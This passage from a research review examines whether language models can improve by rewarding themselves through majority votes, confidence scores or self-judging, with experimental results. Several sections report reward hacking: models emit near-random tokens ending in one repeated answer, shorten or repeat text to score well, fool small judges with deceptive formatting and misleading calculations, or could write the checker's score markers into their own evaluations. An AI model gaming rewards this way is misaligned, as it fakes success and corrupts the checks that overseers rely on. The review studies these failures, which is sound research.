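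They also tried adding a limited number of answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Whether these were added early, late or evenly through training made little difference. On competition mathematics, the added answers raised average final accuracy by 1.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. On school mathematics, where self-training already took both models almost to DeepSeek-V3's level, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. So the added answers helped mainly when DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better than what the model could reach through self-training alone.

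### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Facts need separate treatment because a model can do little to make up for not having learned a fact by thinking harder. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation-verification gap. A computational gap exists when a solution is harder to find than to check, as in Sudoku. A factual gap exists when a fact is harder to recall than to recognise, such as a name that is easier to pick from a list. An aesthetic gap exists when a model prefers writing that is better than its own, and nobody can measure this gap objectively.

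The experiment on the factual gap taught models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. It used 25 facts in each of six subject areas, and models from four families in two sizes each. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

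The most awkward result for self-judgement came when Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new cure to replace one they had already learned. The models named the new cure when asked for one, but often accepted both when asked to check each. The new training text had not said that the old answer was now wrong. A judge in this state could approve two contradictory answers and have no basis for choosing between them.

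Frontier models show a similar pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about half the time. When shown possible scores, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often models recalled the right answer.

This seems to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on factual questions, but Davidson and colleagues supplied the answer to be checked, and in half the cases it was right. In a self-evaluation loop, the model has to produce the right answer before it can select it. If that answer never appears among its guesses, being able to recognise it doesn't help. The gap also depends on how often a fact appeared in training. With too little exposure a model can neither recall nor recognise the fact, and with enough it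 can do both. A loop could use only the facts in between, which the model recognises more reliably than it recalls, and Davidson and colleagues did not test whether training could exploit them.

### Three votes and a ceiling

A small calculation shows where a loop based on agreement can end up. Take questions with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. The model answers three times, and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three answers are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

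p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Now suppose training makes the model answer as the majority did, so the majority's chance of being correct becomes the new p, and the process repeats. Each round, p rises for a question that starts at 0.60 and falls by the same amount for one that starts at 0.40. The last column gives the mean p for 100 questions, 60 starting at 0.60 and 40 at 0.40.

| Round | Starts at 0.60 | Starts at 0.40 | Mean accuracy |
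|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.520 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.561 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.594 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.600 |

Mean accuracy rises towards 0.60 but can't exceed it. At that limit, the model answers 60 questions correctly every time and the other 40 incorrectly every time. Its samples for each question all agree, so another vote wouldn't change its answers.

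The model is approaching a fixed limit, but for the first four rounds each gain is larger than the one before. Someone who saw only those rounds might conclude that its improvement was accelerating.

The original model could also have reached 0.60 without any training, by voting over a very large number of samples for each question. After training, it needs little computation to reach that accuracy, which is sharpening again. The model cannot tell which group a question belongs to, and an answer it gives 60% of the time gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong. If the group sizes were swapped, with 40 questions at 0.60 and 60 at 0.40, mean accuracy would start at 0.48 and fall towards 0.40, while agreement among the samples would rise exactly as before.

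The example assumes that the votes are independent, training copies the majority perfectly, no new questions arrive, and learning about one question doesn't affect another. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. A different number of votes would change the speed. None of this removes the basic problem that voting favours whatever the model already prefers.

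He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a more general version. They assume that the majority answer to a question never changes and that each round of training makes it more likely, and they conclude that the model's probability of giving that answer approaches 1. Training to the optimum in each round would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), where β here is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model, but actual training takes smaller steps.

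They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using its confidence in its own text as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. In the other three, the model's main answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. So the theorem is a good approximation for single problems, though its assumption that the majority answer never changes can fail.

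### When errors spread from one question to another

A real network uses the same parameters to answer different questions, so training on one question changes its answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) works out when this sharing makes a loop collapse. It aims to explain why He and colleagues found that training was stable on up to 128 problems but eventually went wrong on 512 or more.

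Ding again uses two-answer questions and three votes. The average push on a question is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is now the probability of one particular answer, say "yes". This is algebraically the same as the gain in one round of the example above, 3p² − 2p³ − p. The new part is how the questions connect. Each question's leaning towards "yes", measured in log-odds, is

z_i = u_i + λv

u_i is specific to question i, while v is shared by all the questions, like a general habit of saying "yes". λ sets how strongly v affects each question.

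Suppose half the questions lean towards "yes" and half towards "no". Their pushes on v cancel until chance in the sampling nudges v towards "yes". Confidence then rises on the questions that lean "yes", so they push harder, and falls on those that lean "no", so they push less. The nudge grows as long as the questions are fairly undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, greater confidence weakens a question's push, so the nudge dies away.

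What happens next is a race. Each question is becoming more confident in its own answer, and once it leaves the undecided range it is safe. But with N questions in training, each one's own parameter gets only 1/N of the updates, while the shared parameter gets a contribution from all of them. More questions therefore leave more time for the common habit to take over. The critical number is roughly

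N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial nudge and G is larger when the questions start out less certain. Doubling the coupling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

In one set of simulations, the model started with about 62% probability on its preferred answer to each question, and that answer was correct for 80% of questions. Accuracy stayed near 80% as long as the number of questions was below a critical number of about 536. Above that, the model drifted to giving the same answer to every question, and accuracy fell to 50% while the votes became almost unanimous. The influence of the other questions made the model give wrong answers to questions it would have got right on their own.

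Sharing can also protect a model. If becoming more confident on one question makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, those questions leave the undecided range sooner. In the simplified model, a strong enough effect prevents collapse however many questions there are. An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that such generalisation can help. They trained separately on six problems where the model's favoured answer was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. The model's preferences on those two were apparently sound and only needed strengthening.

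Ding then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare the sums of two groups of digits. Designing the network without a shared tendency to answer "yes" prevented collapse completely, and adding the tendency back caused it, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this setting. Predicting collapse was much harder. Forecasts based on the loop's state before training ranked the risks fairly well but underestimated them, and they were right no more often than always predicting collapse. One version that should have been almost perfectly safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

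Rewarding the network for balancing its "yes" and "no" answers stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned a different rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the figure of 536 can't be used to estimate how many problems a chatbot could safely train on. Ding's results are more useful for showing that adding unlabelled questions can make a self-evaluation loop less stable, even when the model is right about most of them.

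### Can a model learn from itself what it does not know?

A broader objection to every version of the loop is that a model's writing comes from what the model already contains, so training on it can't add new information about the world. This objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. For example, you can't learn the route of a road planned in 2005 from a map printed in 1990, however carefully you study it.

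Huang and colleagues accept the objection and reply that self-improvement works through computation. A model can contain information in a form it can't readily use, and computation can make that information usable. Anyone who can multiply has all the information needed to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but few people could name them at once. Finding 83 and 97 takes some effort, but checking them takes a few seconds, and someone who remembers them doesn't have to find them again. Similarly, the axioms of geometry imply its theorems, but people still had to discover those theorems by deduction.

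The reply is convincing for knowledge that follows from information the model already has. This includes most of mathematics, the solutions to puzzles, what a given program will do, and contradictions within that information. It also includes AlphaZero's skill at chess, which follows entirely from the rules.

The objection is equally convincing for facts that can't be derived from what the model has learned. No amount of reasoning will produce last night's lottery numbers or a boiling point that nobody has measured. The objection also applies to facts that have changed since training and to false claims repeated consistently in the training data.

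Half-learned facts fall between the two. The model has the information, since it can recognise the right answer, but it may never produce that answer. More computation might help by generating more candidate answers, though experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning alone does little.

Even where the reply holds, it shows only that improvement is possible. The 40 questions that went wrong in the voting example could all have been arithmetic, with answers that follow from rules the model had already learned. The loop would still have settled on the wrong answers, because it picked the most common answer instead of working through the rules. A proof checker avoids this problem because it applies its built-in axioms and rules without error, though it adds no mathematical facts beyond them. As He and colleagues point out, it also stays just as reliable as the model produces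 harder proofs. For deductive knowledge, then, a model may lack a dependable way to check its steps, and for facts about the world it also lacks the evidence.

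## Experiments that reward agreement or confidence

In the experiments closest to the strong form of the question, researchers give a model questions without answers and compute the reward from the model's own outputs. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, because the researchers can use an answer key afterwards to check whether the model improved.

### Training on the most common answer

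The idea goes back to *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), the paper behind the forum post about iterating. The model answered each training question several times and was then trained on the solutions that reached the most common answer, as if they were worked examples. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, although the training used no answer key. The training was a single round of ordinary fine-tuning, and the labels stayed fixed throughout.

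Reinforcement learning can repeat the majority vote at every step, using the updated model. Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Each sampled solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. "Test-time" means the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

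He and colleagues ran TTRL on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, going through them 100 times. After training, a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 48.9% of the problems correctly in single attempts. Before training, a vote over 1,024 samples per problem had scored 37.3%. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 68.1% after training and 50.8% before.

In the simple voting example, accuracy could never exceed the original model's accuracy under voting. Real networks can evidently do better, presumably because training on one problem changes how they approach others. The test had only thirty problems, and the larger model's gain amounts to about five of them. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a similar result on 500 problems, where TTRL raised the same model's accuracy under a 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2%.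 The vote, which serves as the judge, therefore improved along with the answers, as a recursive loop requires. These results don't show how long that can continue.

*R-Zero* (2025) removes the human questions as well. One model sets problems and another solves them, and the solver is rewarded for matching the majority of its own sampled answers. The setter's reward is highest when about half of those samples agree, and a penalty discourages repetition. This keeps the problems near the limit of what the solver can do, but it also concentrates training on problems where the majority answer is usually less reliable than it would be if nearly all the samples agreed.

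### Rewarding confidence

Voting only works if a program can compare the answers, which makes it awkward for essays and most open-ended work. Confidence doesn't have this limitation. Intuitor, a method from Zhao and colleagues (2025), rewards what it calls self-certainty. At each position in its text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer:

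r(x, y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, y is an answer of T tokens, and the sum runs over every position t. U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, equal probabilities of 25% would score 0, probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score about 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score about 2.08. The score does not depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

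Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a closely related method, entropy minimisation, which rewards a model for reducing entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. Their token-level reward is minus the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. Their trajectory-level reward is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cautions that results with such rewards do not establish that low entropy guarantees correct reasoning.

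*Genius* (2025) comes closest to a value function, because it estimates the value of individual steps by having the model simulate continuations from them. These estimates can only reflect the model's own assessment of the continuations, since there is no answer key for counting how many end correctly.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (*SpeCal*, 2026) compared several of these rewards directly. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on hard mathematics questions, using eight samples per question. The table shows average accuracy (%) across six mathematics tests.

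| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 37.7 |
| Token-level entropy | 37.2 | 22.4 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 40.2 | 22.1 |
| Self-certainty | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Majority voting | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| Majority voting with SpeCal | 45.6 | 50.3 |
| Correct answers | 46.7 | 51.1 |

Training on majority votes produced accuracy within about four points of that from training on correct answers. Rewarding confidence did worse, and on the second model, training with either entropy reward lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

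SpeCal keeps the voting reward but changes how much each question and answer counts. It sets these weights using the model's hidden states, which are its internal activations for each sampled answer. A question counts most if the hidden states of its eight answers differ, but not in too many unrelated ways. An answer counts more if its hidden states differ from the rest along directions that the others also vary in. SpeCal closed about three quarters of the gap between training with voting and training with correct answers. However, the default settings scored best when Tang and colleagues varied them, so the choice of defaults may have relied partly on the tests' answer keys.

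### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) provided the most useful early evidence on how long these gains last. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority voting on three sets of problems separately, with 32 attempts at each problem, and tested it on other problems. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained on correct answers. Its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with all three sets, and with two of them the peak matched that of the copy trained on correct answers.

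The third set was DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward shot up. The copy trained on correct answers kept improving slowly. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the model a high reward. A similar collapse appeared on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

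Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training when performance peaked, and setting aside 1% of DAPO with known answers was enough to find that point. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back an outside check for the most important decision in the process, which is when to stop.

The second was to collect all the votes from the original model before training and never update them. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, so the repeated voting that makes this a loop seems to have added little. Wilson and colleagues found otherwise with another Qwen model. Votes from the frozen original were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them gave much less of the update that correct answers would have produced. I don't think the question is settled.

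The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy then held up over three passes through the data and became comparable to the accuracy from training on the full set with correct answers. The remedy worked even when the researchers picked the easy problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed, which requires no answer key. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for self-evaluation. But the model doesn't train on the problems that are hard for it, and at some point it would have to learn from those.

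### Five rewards and several ways to fail

He and colleagues tested whether better tuning could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on the DAPO problems with majority voting, self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and the probability of the whole answer. For each reward they varied four settings: how random the samples were, how many updates the model made from each batch, how strongly it was penalized for moving away from the original model, and how many attempts it made at each question.

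Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and tuning mostly changed how long that took. Even with the most stable settings combined, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data. The penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, delayed the collapse of majority voting by only about 40 steps.

Using more votes made training less stable. With 32 attempts per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote measures the model's preference more accurately, but it also strengthens that preference faster, even when it's wrong.

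The rewards failed in different ways, mostly for reasons visible in their formulas:

- **Probability of the whole answer.** This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003. The model learned to write answers that were far too short. He and colleagues think that correcting for length would probably help.
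- **Entropy.** Both entropy rewards take an average over the tokens, so a long answer loses nothing by being long. Repeated text is easy to predict, and adding more of it lowers the average uncertainty. The model learned to repeat itself.
- **Majority voting and self-certainty.** These declined more gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data at its best settings. Voting looks only at final answers, so it doesn't directly reward odd habits in the text. Self-certainty is less aggressive than maximising probability outright.

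The claim that every method collapses regardless of tuning is slightly too strong for self-certainty. It remained stable in several of He and colleagues' own tests, but barely improved the model. Tang and colleagues gained seven points with it on one model and almost nothing on the other.

### Why small sets of questions are safer

Ding's coupling model was meant to explain why training stays stable on up to 128 problems but fails on 512 or more. That result comes from He and colleagues, who trained the same model by majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds. Training collapsed in every run on 512 problems and in none on 32.

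They suspect that with few problems the model memorises an answer to each, which leaves its general behaviour mostly intact. Consistent with this, after 600 steps on 32 problems, its output probabilities had a divergence of 0.057 from the original model's, about half as much as on 512 problems.

This helps explain why test-time training is usually safe. Once the model always gives the same answer to each question in a small test, every vote is unanimous and the advantages are all zero, as Shafayat and colleagues saw on the 30 AIME problems. The training is stable only because the model has stopped learning from it. That is fine if you want better answers to 30 particular questions, but it won't produce sustained improvement.

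He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems they picked because its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet the model had improved on AIME and AMC problems outside the training set. It can't have improved by learning the right answers to the 32 problems.

### How wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues have a good explanation for part of this. Each training step combines many questions into one change to the network. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but many wrong votes could do harm by pushing the network in the same direction.

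To test this, they computed two updates from the same samples for each of five Qwen and Llama models, one using majority votes and the other using correct answers. They compared the updates by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the voting update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of those questions.

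The pattern of errors mattered more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the expected update still pointed the same way. When they flipped labels according to the length of the answer instead, the cosine fell to 0.29 at 20% and became negative at about 31%. A judge that makes many unrelated mistakes may therefore be safer to train on than a more accurate one with a consistent bias. Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.90, apparently because it favours confident answers to every question.

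So majority voting can move a model in the right direction at first, even when many individual votes are wrong. But it produced a less accurate model than training with correct answers did. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy under a 64-sample vote on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct answers. Over nine consecutive steps, the voting errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

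Wilson and colleagues trained for twenty steps of 256 questions each, or about 5,000 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and settings were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Wilson and colleagues probably stopped during the helpful phase of training, before the harmful one began.

### Which models can learn from their own votes

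Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested majority voting and self-certainty as rewards on several Qwen and Llama models. With 1,024 training questions, majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already had a great deal of extra training on mathematics. That model improved at both mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Models trained on self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried.

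According to Rahman and colleagues, the successful models were those whose reasoning supported their answers. Even when trained on correct labels, the Llama models reached a high training reward faster than the Qwen models but improved less on new questions. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't justify them, apparently because the models had memorised the answers. Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its smaller improvement.

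Rahman and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, keeping only reasoning that led to correct answers. After this training, the model did improve with majority voting. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The Llama model in Tang and colleagues' comparison fits this pattern, since it had also learned from another model's written reasoning.

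So the stability found in a mathematics-specialised model isn't a fixed property of the Qwen family. But the repair depended on reasoning that had already passed an outside check, so a model that later learns from its own votes may still be benefiting from that earlier supervision.

He et al. used the difference between models to predict which ones are worth training. Their Model Collapse Step is the point in majority-vote training when fewer than 1% of the rewards match those an answer key would give. By then, nearly all of the model's answers to a given question agree, and they are nearly always wrong. Across seven models, those that reached this point later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running that training on all seven.

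He and colleagues say that their measure needs no correct answers, but its definition seems to require them, since someone must know the correct answers to tell whether the rewards agree with them. The measure may still be a way to choose a model that takes little compute, although seven models is a small sample. It doesn't let a model detect its own collapse.

### What the models actually learned

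Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. Qwen models in particular benefit, and most of the results above come from Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a model's score, then a higher score after majority voting doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes.

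Wilson and colleagues found that a random reward produced updates with almost no systematic relation to those from correct answers, while majority voting produced updates in the same direction as correct answers. The votes therefore contain useful information, even for Qwen. But the measurements don't show how much of the final gain came from that information and how much would have come from almost any training. A run with random rewards on the same model and questions would make a good control.

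Some of the gain may come just from learning how to present an answer. Before training, Tang and colleagues' Qwen model scored 11.5% on GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, where guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the marking program often couldn't find a valid answer. After majority-vote training on mathematics alone, the model scored 43.6%. On ARC-c, another multiple-choice science test, its score rose from 29.7% to 91.3%. Mathematics questions with no answers supplied can hardly have taught the model that much science. It probably already knew a lot of it and became better at completing its answers properly. The models may also have seen some of the test problems before, as He and colleagues mention.

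Training can also raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, so its average accuracy is 27.5%. With 64 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has about a 96% chance of solving the second. If training makes it always right on the first and always wrong on the second, average accuracy rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%.

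Similarly, Song and colleagues found that after repeated self-training, large batches of attempts became less likely to contain a correct answer. Wilson and colleagues' results are more mixed. Training with majority voting raised accuracy by 23.7 points for single answers but by only 2.6 points for a 64-sample vote. Training with correct answers raised it by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Voting therefore mostly made the model give its preferred answer more reliably, as sharpening predicts.

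However, training also corrected some of the model's majority answers. Of the 66 hardest test problems on which its majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as repeated sampling would explain. Training on majority votes also didn't narrow the range of problems the model could solve compared with training on correct answers. Halfway through training, pass@64 on the hardest problems was 86.2% with voting and 85.5% with correct answers. Both trained models could still solve a narrower range of problems than the original model, which this comparison doesn't include.

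### Would larger models do better?

All of these reinforcement-learning results come from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. For models of that size, there is fairly strong evidence that majority voting can produce real gains in mathematics without an answer key, and that long training on many questions usually ruins those gains. It is much less clear whether a frontier model would also collapse.

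In He and colleagues' experiments, larger models became unstable sooner. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did so well before the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. He and colleagues suggest that larger models adapt more quickly to errors in the reward. However, Qwen3 models lasted longer than comparable Qwen2.5 models, and some kinds of additional training also helped. More than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been trained on written reasoning, while reward accuracy for the plain Qwen model fell to nearly zero within 200 steps.

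Frontier models are much larger and have had far more training in reasoning, so their initial votes should be more accurate. That should help, but it also leaves fewer mistakes to correct on familiar problems. On unfamiliar problems, their votes may be no better than a small model's votes on competition mathematics. Voting would be of limited use for research plans, because two good plans rarely end in the same short answer, so the model would have to assess the plan itself.

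## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers

A model can also judge its own essay or research plan by explaining in words what is wrong with it and giving it a mark, which training can use as the reward. This works for far more kinds of work than voting does, but a persuasive answer can earn a high reward even if it is poor. For recursive self-improvement, the most important result is whether the model's judging improves along with its answers.

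### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write answers and mark them. They started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on two datasets. The first contained 3,200 instructions with good human-written responses. The second contained 1,630 examples of marking, built from responses that people had ranked. A language model wrote the marks and the reasons for them, and they kept only those that agreed with the human ranking.

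That was the first round. Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate Llama model, which stayed fixed, wrote new instructions.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each one.
3. The same model marked every response out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the average became the response's score.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores formed a preference pair. Training made the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

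Only two of the three training rounds used the model's own scores. Its answers improved in both. When GPT-4 compared the responses, the second-round model beat the first-round model on 55.5% of instructions and lost on 11.7%. The third-round model beat the second-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

The model also became a better judge. Yuan and colleagues measured how often it ranked two responses in the same order as people had. It did so 65.1% of the time without the marking examples and 78.7% with them. The two self-rewarding rounds raised this to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Human rankings therefore account for nearly 14 points of the improvement and the loop for 3. The loop's gain is still a small but real case of the recursion that the proposal needs, and it came without any training in marking. Yuan and colleagues think the model judged better because it had become better at following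 instructions in general, including instructions to mark.

Some of the gain in answering may be due to length, since the average response more than doubled in length over the three rounds and judges tend to favour long responses. When Yuan and colleagues compared responses themselves, without knowing which model had written them, they also preferred the later models, but they used only 50 instructions. The method did little for mathematics and logical reasoning. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, accuracy fell from 60.3% after the first round to 57.7% after the third. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of its reasoning instead. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helped the model use what it already knew, and they expected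 the improvement to level off.

### A judge of judgements

That loop did not train the judge directly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why such loops stop improving the model. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, they gave the model a third role as a meta-judge, which evaluates the model's judgements.

In Wu and colleagues' version, the model writes seven responses to each instruction and judges each response 11 times. For each instruction, the researchers take the response whose scores varied most, since the judge was evidently least certain about it. The model then compares its judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and decides which is more accurate. The judgements that do best and worst form a preference pair for training the model to judge, alongside the usual pairs for training it to answer. To stop responses growing longer, the researchers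 choose the shortest of those with nearly equal top scores.

The meta-rewarding experiment ran for four rounds, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on Yuan and colleagues' marking examples. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares responses and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones, the original model's win rate was 22.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding, with the same length control as meta-rewarding, raised it to 34.9% after three rounds and 35.5% after four. Meta-rewarding raised it to 35.5% after three rounds and 39.4% after four, so it was still improving when self-rewarding had nearly stopped.

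Training the judge did not solve the problem of saturation. Wu and colleagues trained it only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed biases. After one round of training, the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher mark 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgements gave the same mark, it chose the one it saw first 88% of the time, up from 48%. Training also raised the judge's average mark from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

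The evidence that the judge improved is also mixed. When each model picked the best and worst of seven responses, GPT-4 agreed with the meta-rewarded model 79.3% of the time after four rounds, ignoring ties. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 78.4%, so by then the extra training made almost no difference on these pairs. On pairs that GPT-4 chose, the gap was wider, at 59.5% against 53.1%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds.

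A meta-judge needs correcting as much as a judge does. Adding another judge above it wouldn't help much if the same model were also used as that judge, because a bias toward high scores could spread to every level.

### The verdict as the only reward

In *RLSR*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a language model's verdict as the only reward in reinforcement learning, without showing the judge a reference solution. They tried this on two tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

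One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 7 × 3. The other task was integration. Finding the integral of xeˣ takes some technique, but anyone can check the answer (x − 1)eˣ by differentiating it, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)eˣ = xeˣ.

Simonds and colleagues report that training a model on its verdicts about its own answers gave results comparable to training with a formal checker. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did well enough on integration problems to qualify for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. They also built a version in which a model writes its own practice problems, solves them and marks the solutions.

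In most of these runs, though, the judge stayed fixed while the answers improved. This matches the case in Sun and colleagues' equations where judging never improves (β = 0), so answering can improve only until it catches up with judging. The experiment supports the claim that a model's verdict can replace a checking program on tasks that such a program could handle, but it provides little evidence about whether the judge would also improve.

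Small models also failed badly as judges, because the models in training quickly learned to win undeserved approval with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. GPT-4o resisted these tricks. Simonds and colleagues suggest that judges may become reliable faster than models become good at fooling them, at least in formal reasoning. That is possible, but a small model that learns from GPT-4o's verdicts isn't judging itself. When a model does judge itself, any improvement that makes it harder to fool may also make its answers more persuasive.

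Zhou (2026) is much less optimistic in a more recent paper, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. He or she argues that this kind of training falsely assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks whether the answer is correct. Integrals are probably among the easiest cases for a model to judge, because it can differentiate the answer and compare the result with the original function. It has no such procedure for deciding whether a business plan will work, so it may rate a fluent but mistaken plan above a sound one.

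### Training the judge itself

In *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the model's only task is judging. It reads a response written by another model and a list of criteria, then judges whether the response meets each one. A criterion might be that a medical answer asks for missing information, or that every sentence begins with a particular word.

Training takes two passes. In the first, the model writes eight separate evaluations of the same response, each with its reasoning and a YES or NO for every criterion. In the second, a copy of the model checks each evaluation and scores it from 0 to 4 for the accuracy of its verdicts and the clarity of its reasoning. This score is the only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the model's new parameters, so any improvement in judging carries over to the checking.

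An earlier design, in which the checker also answered YES or NO, failed. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy on the validation examples only went from 72.9% to 73.0%. Because the judge and the checker shared their parameters, training that made the judge say YES more often also made the checker say YES more often, and each YES from the checker counted as reward. When the checker instead gave a score from 0 to 4, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. Liu and colleagues also had to reject any evaluation that contained the markers the checker uses for its score, because the judge could otherwise have given itself a 4 by writing that score in its evaluation.

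They don't claim that changing the format removes every shortcut, and they expect the loop to go wrong if it runs for too long. To decide when to stop, they use 100 validation examples whose labels people have verified. Every ten steps they calculate

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3

A is the share of criteria that the judge gets right. The error e is the average distance between the checker's score and the score it should have given, divided by 4 so that e lies between 0 and 1. For instance, if the judge got half the criteria right, the checker should have given it a 2. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the version of the model with the highest V.

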